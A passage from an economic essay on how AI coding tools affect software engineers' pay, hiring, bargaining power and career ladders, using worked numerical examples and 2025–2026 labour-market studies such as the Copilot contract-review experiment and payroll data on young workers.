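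Pay can fall behind output even if nobody new enters the field, because a firm has only so many valuable projects ready to start. Suppose a firm has eight projects, worth $400,000, $350,000, $300,000 and so on down to $50,000. Its four engineers each finish one project a year, so they do the four best, and the fourth engineer adds $250,000. If AI doubles everyone's output, the firm completes all eight, and the fourth engineer adds only the last two, worth $100,000 and $50,000. The average value per engineer rises 38 percent, but the value the fourth engineer adds falls 40 percent, and that value limits what the firm will pay.

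This effect requires only that a firm's next project be worth less than the ones it has already chosen, which is nearly always true. It doesn't require a fixed amount of work, so it isn't the lump-of-labour fallacy. How long it lasts depends on how quickly firms think of new projects as good as the old ones. A firm's list of projects is more or less fixed over a few months but can grow a great deal over several years, and engineers can also move to firms with longer lists. So the effect is more likely to hold pay down temporarily than permanently.

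### When everyone has the same tool

An engineer with a better tool than everyone else can earn a lot from it. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a website that takes ten hours, or $50 an hour. With an AI tool it takes two hours. As long as the usual price is still $500, the freelancer earns $250 an hour.

Then other freelancers get the same tool. Any of them can win customers by charging $450, and someone else will charge $400. The price keeps falling until building websites pays about as much as the freelancers could earn in other work. If that is still $50 an hour, the price of a website ends up at $100. Freelancers who use the tool are five times as productive but earn the same hourly rate as before, while each customer saves $400. A freelancer who refuses to use it has to match the $100 price and earns $10 an hour.

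Freelancers in Bangladesh describe this position in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026). Of the 30 people interviewed, 21 used AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for freelancers, and 13 were in both groups. One designer said that AI takes at most 15 minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days, and that many people were losing their jobs as a result. The sample is small and the evidence is mostly opinion, but it shows that people can see that AI threatens their work and still have good reason to use it.

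An advantage lasts longer when it comes from something that rivals can't subscribe to, such as Sumner's knowledge of Bun.

### Superstars

A tool that everyone has can still widen the gap between the best engineers and the rest. In 1981, the economist Sherwin Rosen published a model of how small differences in talent can produce very large differences in income. This happens only if customers prefer one excellent provider to several mediocre ones, and a provider can serve many customers at little extra cost. For example, recording let the best singer sell to everyone.

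Suppose 1,000 businesses each want one custom program a year. There are 100 engineers, each of whom can serve ten businesses a year or earn $80,000 in other work, so competition keeps the price of an ordinary program at $8,000. Five of the engineers write programs worth $2,000 more to each customer, so they can charge $10,000. Then AI, which we assume is free, lets every engineer serve 100 businesses.

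| | Ten customers per engineer | 100 customers per engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers needed | 100 | 10 |
| Price of an ordinary program | $8,000 | $800 |
| Pay of an ordinary engineer | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Price of a program by one of the best | $10,000 | $2,800 |
| Pay of one of the best | $100,000 | $280,000 |

The best engineers are still worth an extra $2,000 to each customer, but they now collect it from 100 customers instead of ten, so their pay rises from 1.25 times an ordinary engineer's to 3.5 times. Ninety engineers leave for other work. Average pay rises from $81,000 for the original 100 to $180,000 for the ten who remain, while the group's total pay falls from $8.1 million to $1.8 million. If the lower prices attract ten times as many customers, all 100 engineers stay, but the pay gap is just as wide.

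The result depends on the best engineers staying noticeably better than the rest. If AI improves everyone else's work so much that the best are worth only $100 more to each customer, they earn $90,000, less than before. They break even at $200, a tenth of their original advantage.

The evidence on this is divided. Siddiq and Zhang's results suggest that the advantage of strong freelancers is shrinking, and Anthropic found only a modest gap between intermediate and expert users. But Teutloff and colleagues found growing demand for skilled freelancers in some programming work. Nielsen expects agents to widen the gap again, because the important skills will be deciding what to build and choosing the best of the AI's output, but labels this speculation.

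Custom software also fits the second condition less well than recorded music does. An engineer with 100 customers has to understand 100 businesses, and AI has not made customers faster at explaining what they want. The superstar model fits better when one engineer makes a single product that thousands of people can use unchanged. But such products existed long before coding agents, so AI's main effect there may be to let more people try to make them.

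### Where the saving goes

Engineers, customers, employers and the companies that sell AI can all benefit when software becomes cheaper to make. Suppose a program takes $15,000 worth of an engineer's time and sells for $15,000. With AI, it takes $3,000 worth of time and $1,000 of computing, which saves $11,000. Who gets the saving depends on who faces the least competition.

| Who has no close competitors | What happens | Who gets the $11,000 |
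|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The price of the program falls to $4,000 | Customers |
| The firm that sells the program | The price stays at $15,000 and costs fall to $4,000 | The employer |
| The AI vendor | The charge for AI rises from $1,000 to $12,000 | The AI vendor |
| Engineers who can direct the AI | Their pay for the job rises from $3,000 to $14,000 | Engineers |

These are extremes, and in practice the groups share the saving. Customers probably get most of it where new sellers can enter easily, as in the website example. Their gain is the hardest to see because it doesn't appear in anyone's salary or profits.

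An employer keeps more of the gain if it has something rivals can't copy, such as many customers who would find it inconvenient to switch. Many engineers own shares in the company they work for, so they get back part of what the employer keeps. That helps an engineer at a profitable technology company much more than one at a hospital.

AI vendors can charge more when customers have no good alternative, so competition between vendors limits prices. Being able to move work from one model to another puts a firm in a much stronger bargaining position. Even a bill as large as the one for the port of Bun isn't all profit for the vendor, since running the models is expensive.

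Engineers keep a large share of the gain only while few people can do what the employer needs. Early users of coding agents may have had such a rare skill, but Anthropic's results suggest that people in many occupations can learn to direct an agent reasonably well. Getting to know a particular system or customer takes longer.

### Bargaining when one can work alone

An engineer who needs a team of ten to build anything can't easily threaten to leave and build it elsewhere. One who can build a whole product alone has a better alternative to the job, even without ever using it. A common way to model such a negotiation is to assume that the two sides split equally whatever they gain by working together:

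pay = *e* + ½ × (*V* − *e* − *f*)

Here *V* is what the engineer brings in for the firm, *e* is what the engineer could earn elsewhere, and *f* is what the firm would have left after hiring the next-best person or giving the work to an agent. In the example below, *V* is $300,000.

| Situation | Engineer's alternative (*e*) | Firm's alternative (*f*) | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers need a team | $150,000 | $60,000 | $195,000 |
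| This engineer can earn $200,000 alone | $200,000 | $60,000 | $220,000 |
| Many other people can build the same things | $150,000 | $120,000 | $165,000 |

Being able to work alone raises the engineer's pay by $25,000, although the engineer's work for the firm hasn't changed. But if many other people can build the same products, competition brings the engineer's solo income back down to $150,000. The firm can also find a replacement more easily, which improves its own alternative. The engineer's pay at the firm then falls to $165,000, $30,000 less than when everyone needed a team.

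The improvement is also smaller if the engineer can build a product but can't sell it, because a firm's salespeople, contracts and reputation don't leave with the engineer. Someone working alone also pays their own AI bills and takes the risk that the AI vendor will raise its prices or start offering the same product.

An engineer keeps the stronger bargaining position as long as others can't copy what makes the solo business work. Customers who already trust the engineer are hard for a newcomer to win over. A well-designed app is much easier to copy than that trust, since a competitor can describe the app to an agent and soon have a similar one.

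## What has happened to hiring, employment and pay

*State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half of the 239,000 they hired at the 2022 peak. AI is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because hiring of technical staff at the 5,414 large firms that Raymond and Dillon studied began falling in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out and ten months before GitHub Copilot went on sale to large companies.

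The 2022 peak was unusual. Technology firms expanded quickly during the pandemic, and their monthly hiring rose from 2.5 to 3 percent of their technical workforce during 2021. Then the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero to more than 5 percent in under two years. Software costs money now and earns it back later, so higher rates make fewer projects worthwhile. If a project costs $1 million and returns $1.2 million in five years, that return is worth $1.14 million today at an interest rate of 1 percent, but only $0.94 million at 5 percent.

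Comparing firms that bought AI tools with firms that didn't can mislead, because firms that later adopted Copilot had hired especially fast in 2021 and so slowed down more. Raymond and Dillon show that a simple comparison of the two groups around the release of ChatGPT gives contradictory answers about whether AI destroys or creates jobs. The adopters' hiring fell by 10 percent relative to other firms, while their technical headcount rose by 7 percent.

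### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Some employers, including Block and Cisco, say they are cutting jobs because of AI, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reports that the layoff rate in the US information sector doubled within a year to 2.4 percent, the sharpest rise of any industry. The job site Indeed attributes the increase partly to AI.

The information sector is a poor guide to software engineers, though. It includes film studios and telephone companies but leaves out computer systems design, the contracting industry that employs about a third of America's coders, according to *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026).

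A company's own explanation for job cuts is weak evidence too. A firm that hired too many people in 2021 looks better if it attributes the cuts to AI than if it admits the mistake. A company that cuts jobs "because of AI" may also be doing so to pay for heavy investment in AI, which was one of Meta's reasons for its cuts.

### A natural experiment with GitHub Copilot

Raymond and Dillon got around these problems by using the dates of contract reviews. All the firms in their study already paid for GitHub's platform for storing and reviewing code, and each met regularly with GitHub about its contract, on a schedule that predated Copilot. At large firms, legal, security and purchasing staff have to approve a new tool. A scheduled review brings them together anyway, so it is the easiest time to add Copilot. Whether a firm's review fell in February or October 2023 had little to do with its hiring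 plans, so the researchers could compare firms that had reached their review with firms that were still waiting.

A year after the review, firms were about 19 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting, and they were hiring 7.6 percent fewer technical workers a month. The review changed whether a firm had Copilot by then for only about a fifth of firms. If Copilot explains the whole gap in hiring, the fall must have come from those firms and been about five times as large there. The researchers estimate that quarterly hiring at those firms fell by 29 percent.

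The 7.6 percent figure is statistically significant, but the 29 percent figure is much less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 61 percent fall to a 9 percent rise. The average firm had been hiring about 55 technical workers a quarter. The estimates imply that it would hire about 51 after a review, and about 39 if it adopted Copilot because of the review.

The researchers found no significant change in departures, whether people quit or lost their jobs, and they can rule out an increase of more than about 12 percent after a review. They also detected no change in the number of technical workers, but a year of reduced hiring would change that number too little for the study to detect. The average firm employed 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so a 7.6 percent cut in hiring means 16 fewer hires over a year, or 2 percent of the technical workforce.

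Job postings fell by 14 percent after a contract review but stayed open about as long as before, so firms apparently wanted fewer people rather than struggling to find them. To check whether contract reviews simply coincide with budget cuts, the researchers looked at reviews from before Copilot existed and found no effect on hiring. They also found no fall in accountant hiring, which a general freeze on office jobs should have reduced.

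### Which engineers firms stopped hiring

The fall was concentrated among junior workers in jobs that consist largely of coding. Raymond and Dillon used an AI model to estimate how much of each job was coding, based on job descriptions from before Copilot. The share ranged from 47 percent for software engineers to 7 percent for systems engineers and 5 percent for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware. A high share of coding and junior status predicted a fall in hiring only in combination.

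At firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent. The estimated fall for experienced software engineers was 15 percent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Before Copilot, 72 percent of junior technical hires went into the four most code-intensive roles, and adoption cut this share to an estimated 52 percent.

The researchers use a simple identity to interpret the split. If a firm has *T* software tasks, gives a share *m* of them to one group of workers, and each worker in that group completes *a* tasks, it needs

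*L* = *mT*/*a*

workers in the group. Suppose a firm has 100 junior and 100 experienced engineers who each do half the work. Copilot makes everyone 25 percent more productive, the firm takes on 20 percent more work, and the experienced engineers' share of it rises to 60 percent because they now do some coding that they used to hand to juniors. The firm then needs about 77 juniors and 115 experienced engineers. Growth in the total amount of work affects both groups equally, so it can't explain why hiring fell for one and not the other. Either Copilot saves more labour in junior jobs, or firms have moved work from juniors to their senior colleagues.

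Firms also changed whom they chose for experienced posts, even though the total showed "no change". After a review, firms hired about 13 percent fewer outsiders into experienced software engineering posts, while the number they filled internally did not change significantly. The people they chose for experienced posts had 1.3 more years since their first degree, on average, and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to hold a master's degree or doctorate. The total therefore understates how hard the market was for experienced engineers looking for a new employer.

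### How much of the slump Copilot explains

Between 2022 and 2024, technical hiring at the average firm in the study fell from 55.3 people a quarter to 39.2. This is also a 29 percent fall, but it covers all causes and all firms. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot accounts for 10 percent of the fall if every firm experienced only the effect of reaching a review, 19 percent if the larger effect applies only to firms that adopted because of a review, and 51 percent if it applies to every firm that adopted. Even on the highest estimate, about half of the fall is due to other causes, such as interest rates, earlier overhiring and changes in the taxation of software research.

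These results cover an older kind of tool, because the data end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly completed lines of code and answered questions in a chat window. Anthropic launched its business version of Claude Code in August 2025, and Cursor launched its own in October. Agents that complete whole tasks could reduce hiring further and affect more senior engineers. But managers may have cut junior hiring because they expected larger gains than they got, in which case some of that hiring could return. Chen and Stratton's employment estimate for agents is too imprecise to show which has happened.

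### The number of engineers

A study of large firms can't show what has happened to the whole profession, because graduates whom those firms turn away may find work at smaller ones. Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, instead used the monthly household survey from which the US unemployment rate is calculated. They defined coders as people in occupations where programming is an important skill, about 3.7 percent of US workers.

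The number of coders was growing by about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT and has grown by about 1 percent a year since. In industries where more than a tenth of workers are coders, growth has stopped.

Part of the slowdown could have come from trouble in the industries that employ coders. To account for this, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if coders had remained the same share of each industry's workforce. If banks expand their workforce by 2 percent, for example, the number of coders at banks should also rise by 2 percent. If it doesn't rise, something specific to coders has held it back. After this adjustment, the number of coders has still grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than before it. Over three years, that leaves about 8 percent fewer coders than if the old trend had continued.

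The 3 points can't be attributed to AI alone, because the method controls for anything that changes an industry's whole workforce but not for causes specific to coders, such as banks and retailers hiring too many of them in 2021. Raymond and Dillon's results suggest that such causes were large. If Copilot's share of the hiring slump, 10 to 51 percent, also applied here, AI would account for 0.3 to 1.5 of the 3 points. This estimate is rough because the two studies cover different periods and one measures hiring, the other employment.

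US developer employment has kept growing, though more slowly. *Why hasn’t AI killed the software developer jobs?* (2026), by TPRI, a research group at Boston University, counts over 400,000 more US developer jobs than when ChatGPT appeared. A related TPRI report (2026) measures productivity as the country's software output, adjusted for price changes, divided by the number of developers. Productivity grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6 percent a year from 2022 to 2025.

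The acceleration is noticeable but small next to the growth in code. After three years of growth at 6 percent a year instead of 3.9 percent, output per developer was only about 6 percent above the old trend. The true figure could be quite different because software prices are hard to measure, but this is another sign that most of the extra code had not become extra finished software by 2025. The number of developers also rose, so buyers must have been taking enough extra software to keep more developers employed. They might have bought much of it even without AI, because companies have been buying more software for decades.

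### Young developers

The best-known evidence of harm concerns early-career workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. The August 2026 version, which has data up to June 2026, sorts occupations by how much of their work AI could do and compares the most exposed two-fifths with the rest.

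Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 11 percent after November 2022, while employment in other occupations grew by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed occupations is now at 89 percent of its November 2022 level, which is 19 percent below the 110 percent it would have reached had it kept pace. The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

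As at the Copilot firms, the cause is less hiring rather than more departures. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

A fall in hiring should also show up first among young workers. Everyone who was 22 to 25 in 2022 has since left that age group, so the number of workers that age in a given job depends almost entirely on recent hiring. Most workers in their forties got their jobs long ago, so it would take many years of weak hiring to reduce their number by a fifth.

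These figures cover all exposed occupations, including customer service, and the pattern remains when the researchers leave out computer jobs. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which reports that employment among developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 percent since 2024.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. Interest rates seem an unlikely explanation, since the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates barely changes it. Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. In a separate comparison of the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed. The difference fell to 9 points when the researchers adjusted for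 the share of graduates in each occupation. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically significant. Demand for young graduates may have weakened for reasons other than AI, or AI may have weakened it, and the researchers can't separate the two with these data. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records.

One result does point towards AI as a cause. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use its model Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people mostly have Claude do the task, and there was no similar fall where they mostly use it for help. A general slump in graduate jobs wouldn't obviously produce that difference. The result is also a bad sign for junior developers, because coding agents are designed to do whole tasks.

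Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found that unemployment had not risen among workers in heavily exposed jobs relative to other workers, though hiring of young people had softened (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). Anthropic has an interest in the subject, but McCrory's conclusion is much milder than its chief executive's warnings. The finding conflicts less with the payroll data than it may seem to, because US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never got a first job in software doesn't count as an unemployed developer.

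### Vacancies

Job advertisements are more up to date than employment data but harder to interpret. Rachitsky, who writes a newsletter for technology workers and runs a job board, uses a count of openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. Openings for engineers grew by 29 percent in 2024, 15 percent in 2025 and 2.5 percent in the year to November 2026. There are now fewer openings for engineers than in March.

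Indeed's figures look better. According to Tech Times UK, US listings for software developers rose by almost 15 percent between late February 2025 and October 2026, while listings for all jobs fell by 7 percent. Software listings are still about 27.5 percent below their level before the pandemic. Indeed also carries advertisements from hospitals, banks and manufacturers. If demand for engineers were moving from technology companies to employers like these, as Rutt and Collie expect, Indeed's count would grow faster than Rachitsky's. The figures are consistent with such a shift but are far from proving it, partly because the two sources cover different periods and countries.

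Senior roles made up 71 percent of the growth in software listings between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37 percent, and some of these were also senior roles.

Job openings have also stopped being a reliable guide to hiring. Since January 2024, openings for engineers worldwide have risen by 44 percent in Rachitsky's data, while American hiring has fallen by 17 percent. He concludes that good engineers are getting harder to find, though he runs a job board and so has an interest in that conclusion. The two figures also cover different places, so they needn't move together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that AI makes advertisements so easy to write that employers post more jobs they have little intention of filling.

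Product managers, who decide what a product should do, have fared better than engineers. Their openings are up 56 percent since the start of 2023, compared with 43 percent for engineers, and their share of hiring across five core technology roles rose from 16 percent in 2021 to 21 percent. If deciding what to build is becoming the scarce task, some of the benefit may be going to people who aren't engineers.

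### Pay per engineer

Headlines about soaring pay at the top draw on a report that Indeed published in September 2026. *AI Is Hollowing Out Software Jobs* (Duprey, 2026) gives the report's main figures. Advertised pay in the most AI-exposed US occupations has risen by about 46 percent since the start of 2021, compared with 25 percent in the least exposed. For senior jobs alone, it has risen by 45 percent in the most exposed occupations and 28 percent in the least exposed.

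The figures cover exposed occupations of every kind, although Duprey presents this as a report on software pay. They also measure pay in job advertisements, so the average depends on which jobs are advertised. In the exposed occupations, the entry-level share of advertisements fell from 29 to 10 percent between 2021 and 2026, while the senior share rose from 22 to 47 percent. If entry-level jobs always paid $100,000, middle-ranking jobs $140,000 and senior jobs $200,000, the change in the mix alone would raise average advertised pay from about $142,000 to $164,000, or 16 percent.

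Indeed's economists made a similar adjustment for seniority. They estimate that advertised pay in jobs exposed to AI rose by an extra 5.7 percent after ChatGPT's release, but by only 2.4 percent after the adjustment. Duprey takes this to mean that employers are paying for experience in directing AI. The adjustment shows only that more than half of the extra rise came from a shift toward senior jobs in the advertisements.

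Among all developers, including the majority who didn't change jobs, pay has moved much less. *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) puts the US average at about $148,000 in 2025, slightly more than in 2021. US consumer prices rose by almost a fifth over those years, so unless these figures are already adjusted for inflation, average pay buys less than it did. The slow growth is more striking because the share of experienced engineers has grown, which should have raised the average.

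Other studies of occupations exposed to AI disagree about pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers have adjusted by hiring fewer people rather than by changing base pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It finds no effect on employment, but 6.7 percent weaker real wage growth since 2023 in the occupations where people use AI most. It estimates the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The effect was strongest among low earners, and top earners showed no significant change. Most software engineers earn far more than the typical worker, so even this result gives little reason to think that AI has cut their pay so far.

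Slok's own data therefore don't yet show the growth in professional jobs that he predicts.

Most plausibly, the typical engineer's pay has stagnated while senior engineers who change jobs do somewhat better. Pay may have soared for a small group at the very top, as the superstar model predicts, but this would not be visible in averages from job advertisements.

### Total pay and bargaining position

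Developers' total pay has almost certainly risen in dollars since 2021, because there are more developers and their average pay is slightly higher. Whether total pay has risen after inflation is less clear. If the number of developers had grown by 15 percent and average pay by 5 percent while prices rose by 19 percent, total pay would buy only about 1 percent more.

Engineers also seem to have kept little of the gain in productivity. By TPRI's measure, output per developer grew by about 19 percent between 2022 and 2025, while average pay appears to have grown far less. This resembles the earlier example of the website builders, whose customers got most of the saving through lower prices, but the measure of output is too uncertain to show exactly how the gain was divided.

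Judging from the hiring data, the bargaining position of many employed engineers seems to have weakened, though nobody measures it directly. Raymond and Dillon note that when many firms hire less, employed people get fewer outside offers and have less power to negotiate. In the earlier bargaining formula, an engineer whose best outside offer falls by $10,000 loses $5,000 in pay, even if their work is still worth as much to the employer.

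Engineers with long experience of their employer's own systems are better protected, since firms kept filling jobs that require experience with their existing staff. That knowledge makes these engineers expensive to replace, but it doesn't make it easier for them to leave, because it is worth less to other companies.

Openings for technology recruiters have risen by nearly 300 percent since mid-2023, which Rachitsky sees as a hopeful sign for engineers. Companies usually hire recruiters before they hire everyone else. If engineering jobs follow, outside offers should become easier to get.

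### The career ladder

Duprey reports that Indeed's chief executive shares Autor and Thompson's worry that experienced engineers will become scarce if nobody trains juniors, and calls the situation a "vicious cycle". The usual explanation is that firms train too little because rivals can hire the engineers they paid to train. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows that automating junior work can shrink the supply of experienced workers even if no firm hires away workers trained by another.

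In their model, people work for two periods. They can enter a career in which they must do junior work first and senior work later, or take a job that needs no experience and pays the same throughout. Output in the first kind of career is

*S*^α × (*J* + *k*)^(1 − α)

where *S* is senior labour, *J* is junior labour and *k* is the amount of junior work that machines do. Machines can replace juniors but not seniors. Once firms use them, competition pushes junior pay down to the cost of the machine. Senior pay rises, because each senior now has more junior work to build on.

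The table shows an example with α at 0.6 and pay scaled so that juniors start at $80,000. The last column adds a year of junior pay to a year of senior pay, with the senior pay discounted by a third because the worker receives it about 20 years later.

| Cost of automating a junior's work | Junior pay | Senior pay | Value of the career to a beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high to be worthwhile | $80,000 | $120,000 | $160,000 |
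| $76,000 | $76,000 | $124,200 | $158,800 |
| $40,000 | $40,000 | $190,500 | $167,000 |

When automation saves only a little, seniors gain about as much as juniors lose. But juniors lose the money now and get it back decades later, as seniors, so fewer people enter the career. Those who stay away produce less over their lives in other jobs than they would have in this one, so total output falls in the long run, even though each firm was right to automate. When automation saves a lot, senior pay rises enough to make the career worth entering again, and output rises.

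In the model, workers who are already senior when the machines arrive do best, because they get the higher senior pay without having taken the lower junior pay. This makes the fall in output hard to prevent, since any policy that avoids it makes at least some workers worse off.

Asriyan and colleagues tested these predictions on industrial robots in the United States. Industries where robots mostly took over junior tasks lost more jobs, their workforces grew older, and the pay gap between older and younger workers widened. The researchers estimate that robots cut costs enough for total output to rise anyway.

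Beginners in software may be worse off than those in the model. In the model, junior pay falls until everyone who wants a junior job at that pay can have one. The payroll data suggest that employers have kept pay about the same and offered fewer jobs, so a graduate who would accept less money to gain experience may not get the chance. The model's result for small savings is also relevant to firms where a review bottleneck limits the gains from AI. These firms may save too little to make senior careers much better paid, while still hiring fewer juniors.

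Any shortage of experienced engineers would develop slowly. Suppose an industry hires 1,000 juniors a year, who become experienced after five years and work for another 35. It has 35,000 experienced engineers. If it cuts junior hiring by 40 percent, as the firms that adopted Copilot because of a review did, it has 2,000 fewer experienced engineers after ten years, a fall of 6 percent, and 6,000 fewer after twenty, a fall of 17 percent. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, the earlier formula for pay implies that these shortages would raise experienced engineers' pay by about 4 percent after ten years and 13 percent after twenty. The gain for engineers hired before the cut is modest, and it depends on AI still being unable to do senior work in the 2040s.
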